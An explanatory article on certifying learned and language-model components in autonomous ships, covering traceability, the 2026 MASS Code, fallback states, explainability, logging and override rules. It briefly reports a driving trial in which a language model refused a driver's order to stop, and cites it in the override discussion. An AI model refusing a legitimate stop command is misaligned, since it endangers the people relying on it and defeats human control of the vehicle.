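# Certifying machine-learning and language-model components in autonomous ships and other safety-critical systems

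## What a certificate attests and why learned components do not fit

Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a system has met stated requirements for a stated use. It lets people who cannot inspect a system themselves rely on someone who has. For example, a port accepts a foreign tanker's certificate instead of examining its steering gear. Ships have had something similar since the 1760s, when marine insurers at Lloyd's coffee house in London began to grade them. Aviation has had a certification standard for software for more than thirty years.

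The usual ways of checking software rest on assumptions that learned components do not meet. A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Examples include most camera systems that pick out other vessels, language models, which produce text from text, and vision-language models, which also take images. Developers want to use such components on maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS), which can operate to some degree without human interaction.

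### Who certifies a ship

Every merchant ship flies the flag of a state, and that state's government, called the Administration in maritime usage, must have the ship surveyed before registration and at intervals afterwards. It must also ensure that the ship carries the certificates that international rules require, and that inspectors periodically check these against the ship's actual condition. *Surveys, Verifications and Certification*, a guide from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, traces these duties to articles 94 and 217 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

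Many Administrations lack the surveyors to do this worldwide, so they delegate it, mostly to classification societies, which set technical rules for ships and survey them. Germany authorises each society area by area, according to Deutsche Flagge's *Classification societies*. An authorised society then examines construction drawings, surveys ships (especially abroad) and issues interim certificates. The flag state remains responsible. IMO's *Recognized Organizations* tells it to employ people who can oversee the societies and to run extra surveys where it sees the need. SOLAS, the main convention on safety of life at sea, is stricter. As reproduced in South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951 (Act No. 57 of 1951)*, it requires the Administration to "fully guarantee" the completeness and efficiency of every survey.

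A ship has statutory certificates, which are evidence that it complies with conventions and national law, and usually a class certificate, which attests only that it complies with the rules of the classification society that issued it. *Classification societies* (2022), published by IACS, the association whose members class over 90 percent of internationally trading tonnage, says that a class certificate should not be taken as a warranty of safety, fitness for purpose or seaworthiness. Surveyors examine samples rather than the whole ship, in annual, intermediate and renewal surveys over a five-year cycle.

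Classification societies base their rules largely on experience with ships they have already classed, and they class a ship on the understanding that competent people will operate it. But they have little experience with autonomous ships, and when a system replaces the licensed officer who kept the lookout, the certifier has to examine that system.

### From hazard to test

To certify ordinary safety-critical software, developers link each hazard to a requirement, the code that implements it, and a test. For example, an analyst studying the unit that turns a helm order into rudder movement might identify the hazard that the rudder keeps moving after the order ends. The analyst then writes a requirement that an alarm must sound within a stated time if the rudder passes the ordered angle by more than a stated amount. A designer assigns the comparison of the actual and ordered angles to one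 module, and a programmer writes it in perhaps thirty lines. A tester then simulates a rudder that will not stop and times the alarm. Anyone who doubts a line of the code can trace it to the requirement it serves, and from there to the hazard behind that requirement and the test that covers it.

Aviation has taken this furthest. Its software standard, DO-178C, grades software from Level A, where failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where failure has no effect on safety. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026), Level A developers must be able to trace each system requirement through two finer layers of requirements to source code and tests, and back. Code that traces to no requirement is "extraneous" and counts as a finding against the applicant even if it works. Developers also check structural coverage by measuring which parts of the code run during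 the tests they wrote from the requirements. A part that never runs indicates a missing test, a missing requirement, or an unintended function.

Ship software goes through something similar but looser. IACS's *Computer-based systems* (2023) sorts systems by the consequences of failure. Entertainment and fuel monitoring fall in category I, where failure endangers nobody. Alarm systems for propulsion fall in category II, where it eventually could. Steering and propulsion control fall in category III, where the danger may be immediate. For categories II and III the supplier submits a system description for approval, and the society witnesses a factory test, a test on board, and a test of all the ship's systems working together. The reports of the factory and onboard tests list the software versions installed. Before any later change the supplier must analyse its impact, and there must be a way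 to roll back if the new version fails. (The requirement leaves out navigation equipment that SOLAS itself demands, so it shows how societies handle software in general and does not settle what a collision-avoidance system must pass.)

The maritime version's minimum checks are black-box tests, in which the tester sets the inputs and observes the outputs without needing to know how the component works. Such tests appear easier to apply to a learned component, but they still need a pass mark, which comes from the specification.

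Engineers split this work into verification, which checks whether the system meets its stated requirements, and validation, which checks whether those requirements, and the system built to them, suit the intended use. The rudder alarm could pass verification and still fail validation if the stated time turned out to be too long in a narrow channel. Some computer scientists use "verification" only for a mathematical proof that a system meets a precisely stated property for every permitted input, which is usually called formal verification.

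### Where a learned component breaks the chain

The requirement "detect vessels" is less definite than the one for the rudder alarm. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) shows why with the example of a pedestrian. One can write in formal logic that a pedestrian has legs, a torso, arms and a head, but a computer given a grid of pixels then needs a definition of "leg", and no complete one exists either. The same problem applies to vessels, because hull, mast and wake are as hard to define in pixels as the vessel itself, and some vessels, such as kayaks, have no mast.

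*The missing link* (2021) states this mathematically. Let *X* be the set of possible images and *Y* the set of possible answers, such as boxes drawn around each vessel. The task is an ideal function *T* from *X* to *Y* that gives the true answer for every image. The learned component is a function *C*, also from *X* to *Y*, that approximates *T*. The rudder alarm has a written formula for *T*, but nobody can write one for vessel detection. People can only supply examples of *T* by labelling images, and developers use such examples to both train and test *C*. Passing a test therefore shows that *C* agrees with the people who labelled the images, on the images someone thought to collect.

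The next link is between requirements and code. The code of a neural network, the most common kind of learned component, is a short series of multiplications and additions, much the same whether the network looks for ships or for tumours. Its function depends on its weights, the numbers set by training, of which there are often millions. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) concludes that nobody can in practice map individual weights to functions, so DO-178C's traceability objectives cannot be met. Structural coverage is meant to expose unintended functions, but it is too easy to achieve in a neural network. The paper cites a finding that one randomly chosen input exercised 100 percent of a network's code.

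One proposal is to treat the trained network as a set of low-level requirements. DO-178C sets no objectives for low-level requirements at Level D, the lowest level at which a failure still affects safety, so a network can meet the existing standard there. The argument does not extend to software whose failure could sink a ship, and the proposal is limited to low-criticality uses.

The range of possible inputs also makes learned components hard to test. A one-megapixel colour image has three million values, each between 0 and 255, so there are about 10 to the power of 7.2 million possible images. Ordinary software can have large input spaces too, and testers cope by dividing the space into classes that the program treats alike and testing each class. That is hard to do with images because, as *CAMUS* (2019) observes, few of those grids of numbers make sense as pictures, and nobody can describe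 which ones do.

Learned components also complicate the hazard analysis at the top of the chain. In a fault tree, an analyst starts from an accident and works down to basic events, such as a broken wire or a stuck valve. Jungbauer, of the naval electronics company TKMS Atlas Elektronik, points out that an opaque network offers no basic events, so the tree stops at "the network missed the ship". He proposes using explanation methods to extend the tree, for example by finding out whether a classifier recognises a ship by its hull or by the texture of the water around it. This would break one vague error into specific, testable weaknesses, but it would not show that the list is complete.

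### Proof of a property and evidence of a failure rate

Formal verification would avoid much of this difficulty, because a proof covers every input in a region, even when there are infinitely many. Aviation researchers have verified small networks with precisely stated tasks. For cameras, the obstacle is again the missing *T*. A proof needs a formally stated property, and *Generate and Verify* (2020) notes that most of the properties one would want from a perception system have no formal statement.

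Researchers can state properties such as local robustness, which means that *C*(*x′*) equals *C*(*x*) for every image *x′* that differs from a given image *x* by no more than a small amount. Proving this rules out failures from slight noise, but it doesn't show that *C*(*x*) is correct. If the network fails to detect a fishing boat in *x*, the proof establishes that it will also fail to detect the boat in all the neighbouring images.

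Two papers propose ways to make the specification exact. *CAMUS* makes the simulator that generates the images part of the proof. Because the simulator's settings fix where each object stands, "there is a pedestrian here" has an exact meaning. The guarantee then covers images the simulator can generate, and the remaining doubt is how closely those resemble the world. *VERIFAI* (2019) sets the specification for the whole system instead of the component. A rule such as "never pass within 200 metres of another vessel" is exact even though "vessel" has no definition in pixels, and an engineer can search simulated voyages for perception errors that lead to a breach. A system-level specification is probably closer to what a certifier cares about.

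Without a proof, which would exclude failure as long as its assumptions held, testers run the component on many cases and estimate how often it errs. That estimate applies to one particular mix of conditions. *The missing link* defines the mix as the probability of each image occurring while the vehicle operates with component *C* in its operational design domain, the range of conditions for which its designers built it. The mix depends on *C* because a detector that reports a distant ship late lets that ship come closer, which changes what the camera sees next. Results from one detector's voyages therefore do not carry over cleanly to its replacement.

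Murray, Rødseth and colleagues (2022) accept in *Approvable AI for Autonomous Ships* that developers can measure performance within the domain of the training data, but they consider it infeasible to give a guarantee for all possible situations. They also think it unrealistic to certify a ship that keeps learning at sea, since after a while its system would no longer be the one the certifier approved.

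### What a language model adds

Unlike a detector, whose answers have a fixed form, a language model can return any text, and some program has to turn that text into action. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system in which a language model converts a driver's spoken order into a command that the vehicle executes. They gave four models the same thirty orders. One model refused an order to stop. Some answers took under 0.1 seconds, but others took many seconds, which is too slow for steering. The trial was meant to show that such failures exist, not to measure how often they happen, and faster models will shorten the delays. The refusal is a harder problem for a certifier, because few engineers writing requirements for a stop command would think to rule it out.

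The answers can also vary, because a language model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text and usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the model always takes the most likely fragment. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that hosted models give different answers from run to run even at zero. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) explains that this happens mainly because servers process requests in batches of changing size, and the batch size alters the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the affected operations and got identical output from one model in 1,000 runs, but throughput fell by about 61.5 percent.

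So an operator can make outputs repeatable and use that to replay an incident. Repeatability does not guarantee consistency, however. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) points out that two inputs with the same meaning may still produce different outputs. Passing a test with one wording of a traffic report is therefore weak evidence that the system will handle another wording correctly.

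Finally, ship software rules depend on knowing which version is on board, but the model often belongs to another company. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer versioned identifiers, and most publish safety evaluations, but none publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model now in use is the one the company evaluated. The identifier deepseek-chat stayed the same from May 2024 while the model behind it moved through several versions. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites an early example in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran as delivered fell from 52 to 10 percent between March and June 2023, with no change of version.

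An operator can avoid silent updates by running a downloadable model on its own hardware. But Feakins and colleagues stress that safety engineers expect to follow a learned component from data collection through testing, and the buyer of a general-purpose model had no say in its data or training.

### The safety case

Where tracing fails, a certifier can still ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Industry has used such arguments to support certification for over fifty years, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), and a safety case can run to several hundred pages. The writer repeatedly divides a broad claim into narrower ones until each rests on something a reader can check, such as a test report or a proof.

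Feakins and colleagues drew up a safety argument for language-model driving. Their top claim concerns the language-model feature in a particular vehicle. Below it, they consider one hazard, delayed steering, which could occur because the model does not do what people intend or because it answers too slowly. To control misbehaviour, they call for careful choice of a model, evaluation of the chosen model, and guardrails around it. The evaluation found consistent errors, and it was unclear how a safety monitor would work, so they mark those branches incomplete. Readers can see where the argument lacks support, which a list of test scores would not show.

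A safety case can combine different kinds of evidence, which makes it useful for learned components, but it does not supply the missing specification, and a weak case can still be persuasive. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) want to keep the large model out of the trusted core, prove properties of the simpler parts and interfaces around it, test the rest, and monitor the system as it runs. They list combining these kinds of evidence as an open research problem.

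### Which functions on a ship are learned

How much this affects a ship depends on which tasks its builders give to learned components. Makers differ, but the general pattern is as follows.

| Function | Task | Usual technique at present |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Find, classify and track vessels and obstacles | Learned, above all for camera images |
| Collision avoidance | Choose course and speed in traffic | Mostly written rules and optimisation; learned versions in research |
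| Voyage planning | Choose and revise the route | Mostly optimisation over charts and forecasts |
| Fallback handling | Put the ship in a predefined safe state when it cannot carry on | Mostly written rules; vision-language models in research |
| Operator dialogue | Report to people ashore and take their orders | Displays and alarms; language models in research |

Murray and colleagues explain this division by noting that object detection has a fairly constrained domain and can keep improving with better sensors and algorithms, while collision avoidance also depends on what the other ship's officer will do. The COLREG, the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, mostly cover encounters between two ships and rely on good seamanship for the rest. Murray and colleagues prefer a rule-based system for handing control to a human, because the automation has to detect in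 good time that it is nearing its limits.

Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, likewise describe neural networks being used for object recognition, with people ashore who monitor the ship and intervene when the automation cannot cope. The network's errors also affect functions that follow written rules. A rule-based collision-avoidance system that relies on a neural network to identify surrounding traffic will apply its rules to incorrect information whenever the network errs.

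A certifier who cannot trace code to requirements has to ask for three other things, whether under the MASS Code (adopted by the IMO in May 2026 but not yet mandatory) or a classification society's own rules. The first is a record of which regulation the system applied and on what information, so that an outsider can audit its compliance. The second is failure handling that brings the ship to a safe state when a component errs or meets conditions it was not built for. The third is enough evidence to support the failure rate the applicant claims, gathered in the conditions where the ship will sail and on the software version it will carry.

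## The international code for autonomous ships adopted in 2026

In May 2026, IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the MASS Code, the first international safety rules written for autonomous ships, as resolution MSC.595(111). It invited governments to put the Code into effect on 1 July 2026. If an owner now asks an Administration to certify a cargo ship on which a neural network keeps the lookout, the Administration will probably start from the Code. The Code is fairly specific about the documents an applicant has to supply and what the ship should do when something fails, but it gives little guidance on how to decide whether the network is good enough.

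### Scope and legal force

The Code applies to cargo ships under chapter I of SOLAS and to any associated remote operations centre, a place off the ship from which people can operate some or all of the ship's functions. The U.S. Coast Guard gives the minimum size as 500 gross tonnage, though the resolution invites governments to apply the Code to smaller ships as far as practicable. The Code does not cover passenger ships, high-speed cargo craft, warships or government ships on non-commercial service.

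Under the Code's preamble, a ship is a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) if autonomous or remotely operated technology augments or replaces functions that the crew on board would otherwise perform, not simply because it is highly automated. The Code applies function by function, even if people on board handle everything else, so a fully crewed freighter with an autonomous lookout could come under it. The Code applies only if the Administration also considers compliance with other instruments "impracticable or insufficient".

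The Code is non-mandatory, and its provisions use "should" where a binding code would use "shall". Its model certificate is still strongly worded, with an official certifying that the ship's autonomous or remotely operated functions "have been demonstrated to be safe". IACS, by contrast, warns against reading a class certificate as a warranty of safety.

Technology neutrality is one of the Code's stated principles. IMO defines an agent as the human or software that performs or supervises a control action. It does not distinguish between kinds of software, so the same clauses apply to a thirty-line alarm module and a network with millions of weights. The Code does not use the terms artificial intelligence, machine learning or neural network anywhere, including in its certificate forms and its two annexes on the approval process and the description of the ship's intended operation.

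Chapter 10, on software, has headings that also appear in published AI principles, including explainability, accountability and unintended bias, so the drafters probably had learned components in mind. But the paragraph on bias is a single sentence, which states that designers and developers should prevent it. A certifier would have to work out what bias means for a particular component. In a ship detector, for example, it might mean finding white yachts more reliably than dark wooden fishing boats because the training photographs showed more yachts.

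### The safety expected of a conventional ship

The Code requires, for approval, a level of safety, security and environmental protection "expected of a conventional ship". The phrase appears in the objectives, the evaluation criteria and the chapter on risk assessment, but without an accident rate or any indication of which conventional ship to compare with.

Comparing autonomous ships with existing ones should leave other mariners in no more danger than before, and because the comparison covers the whole ship, a strong function can make up for a weak one. But it is hard to turn this comparison into a pass mark for one component. If a camera system misses one small boat in a thousand, whether that is acceptable depends on how many of those boats the radar would catch and how many a human lookout would miss. The lookout's miss rate is hard to measure, because an officer cannot log a boat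 that he passed safely without noticing.

The Code defines intolerable risk as "a level of risk that would neither be negligible nor tolerable", which is circular and does not supply the missing threshold either. Two important limits depend on this definition. A ship in a fallback state should not pose an intolerable risk, and an action to avoid one collision should not create such a risk elsewhere. The applicant and the Administration have to set the threshold themselves.

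### How a ship gets its certificate

The party seeking approval, called the Submitter, works through five steps with the Administration. The steps may overlap, and the Administration may accept a different process.

1. In preliminary design development, the Submitter writes a concept of operations, which describes the ship, its functions, its limits and the part people play. A high-level risk assessment and a first draft of the approval basis, meaning the requirements the ship will have to meet, accompany it.
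2. For preliminary design approval, the Submitter adds a full risk assessment, a summary of which tasks fall to people and which to machines, an analysis of any departures from existing rules, and a verification and validation plan.
3. The Submitter then carries out that plan. Annex 1 recommends model tests or simulations before a full-scale test, but simulation should not replace the full-scale test.
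4. For final approval, the Submitter summarises why the ship is equivalent to one that follows the ordinary rules, and states that it has shown compliance with the approval basis.
5. In operation, any change that alters the concept of operations means repeating the affected part of the risk assessment. IMO's example is a remote operations centre that received approval to control one ship and then takes on a second.

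For a learned component, the verification and validation plan matters most, because the overall process covers the ship and leaves individual systems to that plan. The plan should consider, among other things, high-risk functions, reactions to faults, and "incorrect and unexpected inputs and input sequences and timing". A tester can list the unexpected inputs from a rudder-angle sensor, such as a missing reading, a late one, or an angle the rudder cannot reach, but nobody can list every scene a camera might record that is unlike the training data. A useful plan would have to state how the testers chose their images, who labelled them, and how many misses would count as a failure. Annex 1 allows a plan to include these details but does not mention them.

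The certificate comes with a MASS Record that lists the key systems, the limits of operation, the fallback states and any approved remote operations centres. Each centre also needs a certificate for each ship it operates. The Administration or an organisation it recognises, usually a classification society, may issue these certificates.

#### Provisional certificates

An Administration may also issue a provisional certificate, which lets a ship start operating before its full-scale test. The Submitter must first have tested the individual systems, and the Administration must have accepted any simulation results. The certificate is valid only for a stated period and area. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records a concern that the draft left unclear whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue it. Under the adopted text, the Administration, which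 is the flag state, issues it.

This helps developers, who need data from the waters and seasons in which the ship will sail and cannot easily get it without sailing there. During such tests the ship should have extra protection, such as a mode of operation different from the final design. A person on watch could provide that protection, but would also change what the trial measures. An officer who turns early prevents close encounters that the detector alone might have allowed. A clean record under supervision is therefore weaker evidence about unsupervised operation than the same number of hours without supervision would be.

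#### Software updates after certification

Surveyors should carry out an additional survey after major modifications to autonomous or remotely operated systems, besides the usual periodic surveys. Examples of such modifications include updates "that may affect the compatibility, security and stability of any software system" (part II, paragraph 5.2.2.4).

Suppliers may retrain a detector on new photographs. If the new network fits the same interface, introduces no security vulnerability and runs without crashing, it arguably affects none of the three properties, yet it may miss boats that the old one found. Since the list is only illustrative, an Administration could still insist on a survey, but the owner would have grounds to argue against one. Another clause, II/8.2.5, is broader and calls for the concept of operations to be re-evaluated after any software change, but reviewing that document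 would not reveal the missed boats.

The model form of the MASS Record has a row for each key system but no field for its software version. An Administration could easily add one, along with a checksum of the network's weights, so that a surveyor could confirm that the network on board is the one that passed the tests. This check would not work for a language model hosted by another company. Abraham and Bucknall showed that outsiders cannot confirm that the model in use is the one the company evaluated.

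The Code also does not settle how to treat a ship whose network keeps learning at sea, which Murray and colleagues thought unrealistic to certify. II/9.5 states that systems "should have the ability to adapt to changing environments", which a reader could take as encouraging such learning.

### Operational envelope, design domain and fallback state

Three of the Code's terms describe where a ship may operate and what happens when it can no longer do so. The operational envelope describes the capabilities and limits of the whole ship. An operational design domain is the range in which one system or function can work as intended. Under II/10.1, every piece of software should have an explicit operational design domain. A fallback state is a predefined state that the ship enters when it cannot stay within its envelope. The table applies these terms to a ship that uses cameras and radar to detect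 traffic.

| Condition | Meaning in the Code | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | The ship is within its operational envelope | Cameras and radar both work in clear weather |
| Degraded state | A system has left its design domain, but the ship can stay within its envelope | Fog blinds the cameras, and radar is enough at low speed |
| Fallback state | The ship cannot stay within its envelope and has entered a predefined state | The radar fails too, and the ship stops and holds its position |
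| Unsafe state | The ship is outside its envelope and has not reached a fallback state | The ship carries on at speed with neither sensor |

If the ship can no longer stay in the fallback state, for instance because a current is carrying the stopped ship towards rocks, the operators turn to a contingency plan. The code's use of these terms is not entirely consistent: II/9.6.2 uses "fallback state" for operation at reduced performance after a failure, which could be merely a degraded state under II/8.3.3.

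The scheme works well for detectable failures, but a learned component can also fail without any sign. For example, the detector may miss a grey hull against low sun while the wind, waves and visibility are all within limits. Under the Code's definitions, the ship would still be in normal operation.

Under II/8.3.2.2, an autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is within its design domain. Instruments can check the kinds of limit that annex 2 suggests, such as wind speed, visibility, or the number of ships within six nautical miles, but not whether a camera image resembles the images used to train the network. The network's real limits may depend more on that resemblance than on the wind. The clause can be read strictly, as requiring a separate mechanism for recognising unfamiliar images, or loosely, so that an anemometer and a visibility sensor would be enough.

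#### Independent layers

The Code partly addresses silent failures. Under II/7.9, designers should guard against single failures and foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, mainly through independent mitigation layers. The number of layers should be proportional to the risk. A certifier could therefore refuse to count a second camera network as a second layer if it was trained on the same photographs as the first, because both might miss the same hull. Radar with conventional software would more plausibly count as independent, although it may also have difficulty detecting a small wooden boat. The Code does not define "independent", but the clause is a solid basis for asking what would make both layers fail together.

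The code sets stricter terms for fallback states. Designers should define in advance the conditions for entering each state and the procedure for entering and leaving it, and these should be testable. Depending on the risk assessment, a ship may need more than one independent fallback state available at any time. If the ship tries several in a set order, the MASS Record should give that order. A fixed order suits written rules better than a model that selects a manoeuvre based on the scene. Such a model might still comply if it chose only among predefined states under stated conditions, but its developers would have to show that it did so.

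### Explanations, audits and logs

Clause II/10.4 is the one most likely to cause difficulty for makers of neural networks, because it calls for software to be "transparent and explainable" throughout its working life and in every kind of decision it makes. The chapter of definitions does not define "explainable", although it covers 44 terms, including ones as general as "task" and "system".

A strict certifier could read the clause as requiring the system to explain each decision in a form an officer can follow. A rule-based system can do this by naming the rule and the measurements that triggered it. A neural network can, for example, produce a map of the pixels that most influenced its answer, but the map may not help an officer judge whether the answer is right. A language model can write a fluent explanation, but it may not describe the computation that produced the decision.

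The clause's second sentence supports a more lenient reading. There, explainability is meant to give relevant personnel an appropriate understanding of the technology and how its makers developed it, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. On this reading, a well-documented neural network could pass even if nobody can explain a particular output. The lenient reading is probably more workable, since the strict one would exclude most camera systems now in use. But an Administration that adopts it gets assurance about the development process and very little about any single decision. Neither reading includes a way to measure explainability, such as the share of decisions an officer can correctly predict after seeing the explanations.

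Under II/10.5, on accountability, organisations that develop, deploy or operate the software should have mechanisms for oversight and audit, and the software should be "auditable and traceable to such entities". In DO-178C, by contrast, traceability means that each line of code leads back to a requirement. A shipowner can satisfy the Code's traceability provision by showing who made the network, even if nobody can tell what any of its weights is for. With a general-purpose language model, the owner would also need the model's developer to cooperate with an audit, and would be wise to put that in the contract.

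The logging rules in II/9.10 are more concrete. Systems should store data electronically for at least 30 days, in enough detail "to restore a complete record of the MASS operations", including automated decision-making where applicable. The Administration and accident investigators can request the data. Every MASS should also meet the SOLAS requirements for voyage data recorders, the ship equivalent of an aircraft's black box.

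For a neural network, a complete record would plausibly include the sensor data, the output, and the exact version of the weights, so that investigators could rerun the decision. For a language model, they would also need the full input text, the settings, and servers set up to give repeatable output. Replaying a decision shows what the system did with the information it had, but does not by itself show which collision rule it applied unless the designers made it record that.

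Keeping records for thirty days is enough for an investigation that starts promptly after a collision, but short for finding patterns. Annual surveys should include an inspection of operational records where appropriate, but an owner who kept only the minimum could show the surveyor just the latest month. If a detector fails mainly in winter light, a survey in July might find no record of the failures.

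### The master and the override

IMO wants a human master to be responsible for the ship at all times, however autonomous it is, and to have the means to intervene. The master may be in a remote operations centre, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one should be responsible at any moment.

The crew and remote operators who manage the ship should be able to interpret what its systems report, check the systems' decisions as appropriate, and override them. Under II/8.7.2, they should also "always be able and prepared to take over" without risk to the outcome of the task, and the design should give them ample time and information to do so. The provision does not specify a number of minutes. The time available also depends on when someone notices the problem, so an operator whose only view of the traffic comes from the failing detector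 may get no time at all, while a separate radar picture would give the operator a better chance.

For collision avoidance, the navigation system should ensure that there is a means of complying with COLREG, decisions should be timely, and any action should be based on an assessment of the risk (III/16.4.3). The provision sets no minimum passing distance or test encounters. Because COLREG relies on seafarers' judgement at many points, someone would have to turn its rules into conditions that a computer can check before compliance could be tested.

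The override clause, III/16.5, is easier to test than almost any other part of the Code. The means of overriding the navigation system should be simple, independent of the system it controls, and able to transfer control immediately. A surveyor can trace the wiring, press the button and time the response, including any delay on the satellite link. Because the override should be independent, the clause also rules out a design in which a remote operator stops the ship by typing an order to the language model that is steering it. Such an order can fail, as it did in the driving trial by Feakins and colleagues, where one model refused to stop.

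A navigation system may draw up or modify a voyage plan, but it should not be able to use the plan until the master has approved it and verified that it is correct. This makes voyage planning a workable use for a language model, which could draft plans without being able to act on them. The safeguard then depends heavily on how carefully the master checks each revision, even after many that looked sensible. Small departures from the planned route do not need fresh approval as long as the ship stays within predefined limits, and the system should alert the master if the ship goes beyond them. The Code does not set the size of these limits, and wide limits would give the software considerable freedom.

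### The standards behind the software chapter

Chapter 10 suggests that applicants may use software quality assurance standards to show compliance, and a footnote lists eight standards and guidelines. One is IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, which grades safety functions by how rarely they may fail dangerously. Another is IACS's rules on computer-based systems, which include factory tests and version lists. The other six cover integrated navigation systems, digital interfaces, software quality, the application of ISO 9001 to software, human-centred design in electronic navigation, and cyber risk.

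None of the eight is a standard for machine learning. An applicant who followed them all would have a well-managed software project, with controlled versions, secure networks and tested interfaces. This matters because a good detector on a badly managed computer is still dangerous. But the eight include no dedicated method for judging whether the training images represent the intended waters, or for estimating how often the detector will miss a vessel there.

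The risk-assessment methods that the Code lists are a better fit. One is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), in which analysts look for control actions that would be unsafe in a given situation, such as holding course when a boat lies ahead, without first having to find a broken part. This avoids some of the difficulty with fault trees, which cannot break down a failure such as "the network missed the ship" any further. Analysts can use STPA to show that missing a boat would be dangerous and where another safeguard should go, but not to estimate how often boats will be missed.

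### The argument over goal-based rules

The usual defence of such open wording is that the Code is goal-based, meaning that it sets out what a ship must achieve and lets designers decide how. Kei (2026), in *MASS Momentum*, describes it as a comprehensive, goal-based framework. He is a vice president of ABS, a classification society that stands to do much of the certifying. Rules tied to the cameras of 2026 could obstruct better equipment a few years later, and amending international conventions is slow. During the May session, some delegations warned against creating unintended regulatory barriers where technology and experience are still developing. Few autonomous cargo ships have operated commercially, so a numerical limit chosen now would also be partly a guess.

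The objection is that Administrations have to decide before the evidence is available. Under II/6.2 each Administration agrees the evaluation criteria with the applicant, so each may devise its own test for "explainable" or "robust". Two flag states could reach opposite conclusions about the same detector, and an applicant could register the ship with the less demanding one. The Code limits this a little, because a certificate lapses when a ship changes flag and the new Administration should issue another only when fully satisfied that the ship complies. An owner therefore can't carry a certificate from a lenient flag state to a strict one, but can still choose a lenient flag state at the start.

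Some flag states lack the staff to devise such tests. Delegations told the committee that many developing countries lack the technical expertise and institutions to oversee these ships effectively. These countries are likely to rely on classification societies, as many already do for conventional surveys. This could bring some consistency, because one society works for many flag states, but it would also mean that the societies set much of the standard in practice.

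The goal-based defence also does not cover the whole Code, because IMO describes only part III as goal-based and parts I and II as prescriptive. Each chapter in part III has a goal, functional requirements to meet it and, often, "expected performances" that describe what meeting those requirements looks like. The override clause, which describes a simple, independent and immediate control, is an example. The clauses on explainability, robustness and bias are in the prescriptive part II, but they have no expected performances and are vaguer than the goals in part III.

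The Code could have stayed technology-neutral and still required every applicant to state how often a detection function fails, under which conditions, and with what statistical confidence. The same requirement would work for a neural network, a conventional radar tracker or a human lookout, and it would leave the acceptable failure rate open until there was evidence to set one. The case for goal-based rules supports not prescribing a technique, or even a threshold yet, but it gives little reason to leave out how to measure performance.

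### The timetable and the experience-building phase

IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version of the Code in 2030, together with a new chapter XVI of SOLAS, and to bring both into force on 1 January 2032. Work on the mandatory text should begin in 2028. Several delegations called the timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious but kept to the plan, on the understanding that the committee may change the date when it assesses how mature the mandatory Code is, a step included in the road map.

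Before then, governments and industry are to provide evidence of how the non-mandatory Code works in practice during an experience-building phase. The road map provides for four interim summaries of the data and a comprehensive report. The committee agreed in May to establish the phase, but its working group ran out of time to discuss the framework and left that task to the committee's next session. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) gives the dates as 14 to 18 December 2026, so as of 5 December the committee had not yet decided what the phase would involve.

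Member states had already proposed several designs for this phase. Japan suggested three categories of feedback and a standard form, and South Korea a three-stage approach modelled on the one for ships' ballast water. One Sea, an industry association, wanted standardised data, a search for barriers to new technology, and strict deadlines to keep the mandatory Code on schedule. Some delegations worried about overburdening those who report, and others thought the quality of the rules should take priority over meeting the 2030 date. The committee also postponed until this phase a Saudi Arabian proposal that the Code cover human-automation interaction, which directly affects whether an operator can take over in time.

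Shipping Australia's *IMO's autonomous ship code* argues that the phase should be a stress test of the Code, not a passive reporting exercise. For learned components, whether it becomes one will depend largely on the reporting template, whose data fields are among the draft tasks for December. If ships report only accidents and general impressions, the committee will learn little about detectors, because accidents are rare and failing to detect a boat usually causes no harm. Reports of hours in operation, software versions, operator overrides, and vessels that one sensor found and another missed would let the committee compare ships and see whether an update made a system worse. These reports would also give Administrations their first common basis for deciding what a detector has to achieve.

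## What a classification society asks of a machine-learning system

The MASS Code leaves Administrations to decide what evidence a learned component needs, and many of them will pass the question to a classification society. Seven months before IMO adopted the Code, the French society Bureau Veritas published *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), known as NI692, which lists eighteen documents for an applicant to submit. The documents come from the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which adapts, operates and supervises it. One company may fill both roles. NI692 is a guidance note, so its provisions are recommendations, and it creates no class notation of the kind that ClassNK gives autonomous ships in Japan.

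### What the note excludes

Paragraph 1.2.1 of NI692 sets five limits:

- It covers machine learning only, and so leaves out symbolic AI, meaning systems that follow written rules.
- "Integration of ML systems as components within larger systems" is out of scope.
- It "does not cover language models".
- It leaves out systems whose risk the EU's AI Act classes as unacceptable.
- It leaves cybersecurity to a separate set of rules, NR659.

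The language-model exclusion refers to a table row that lists large language models and foundation models (large general-purpose models) as examples. Vision-language models are not named. Computer vision is in scope, but a model that answers in text is probably excluded.

An owner who wants a language model to draft voyage plans or report to people ashore therefore has no list to follow. Parts of NI692, such as the description of intended use, would transfer easily, but the data documents would not, because an owner using a general-purpose model rarely knows what its developer trained it on. The table's suggested metrics for language tasks, perplexity, BLEU and ROUGE, would not help much either. They measure how well a model predicts text or how closely its wording matches a reference, so a voyage plan that crosses a shoal could still score well on all three.

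### Intended use and risk

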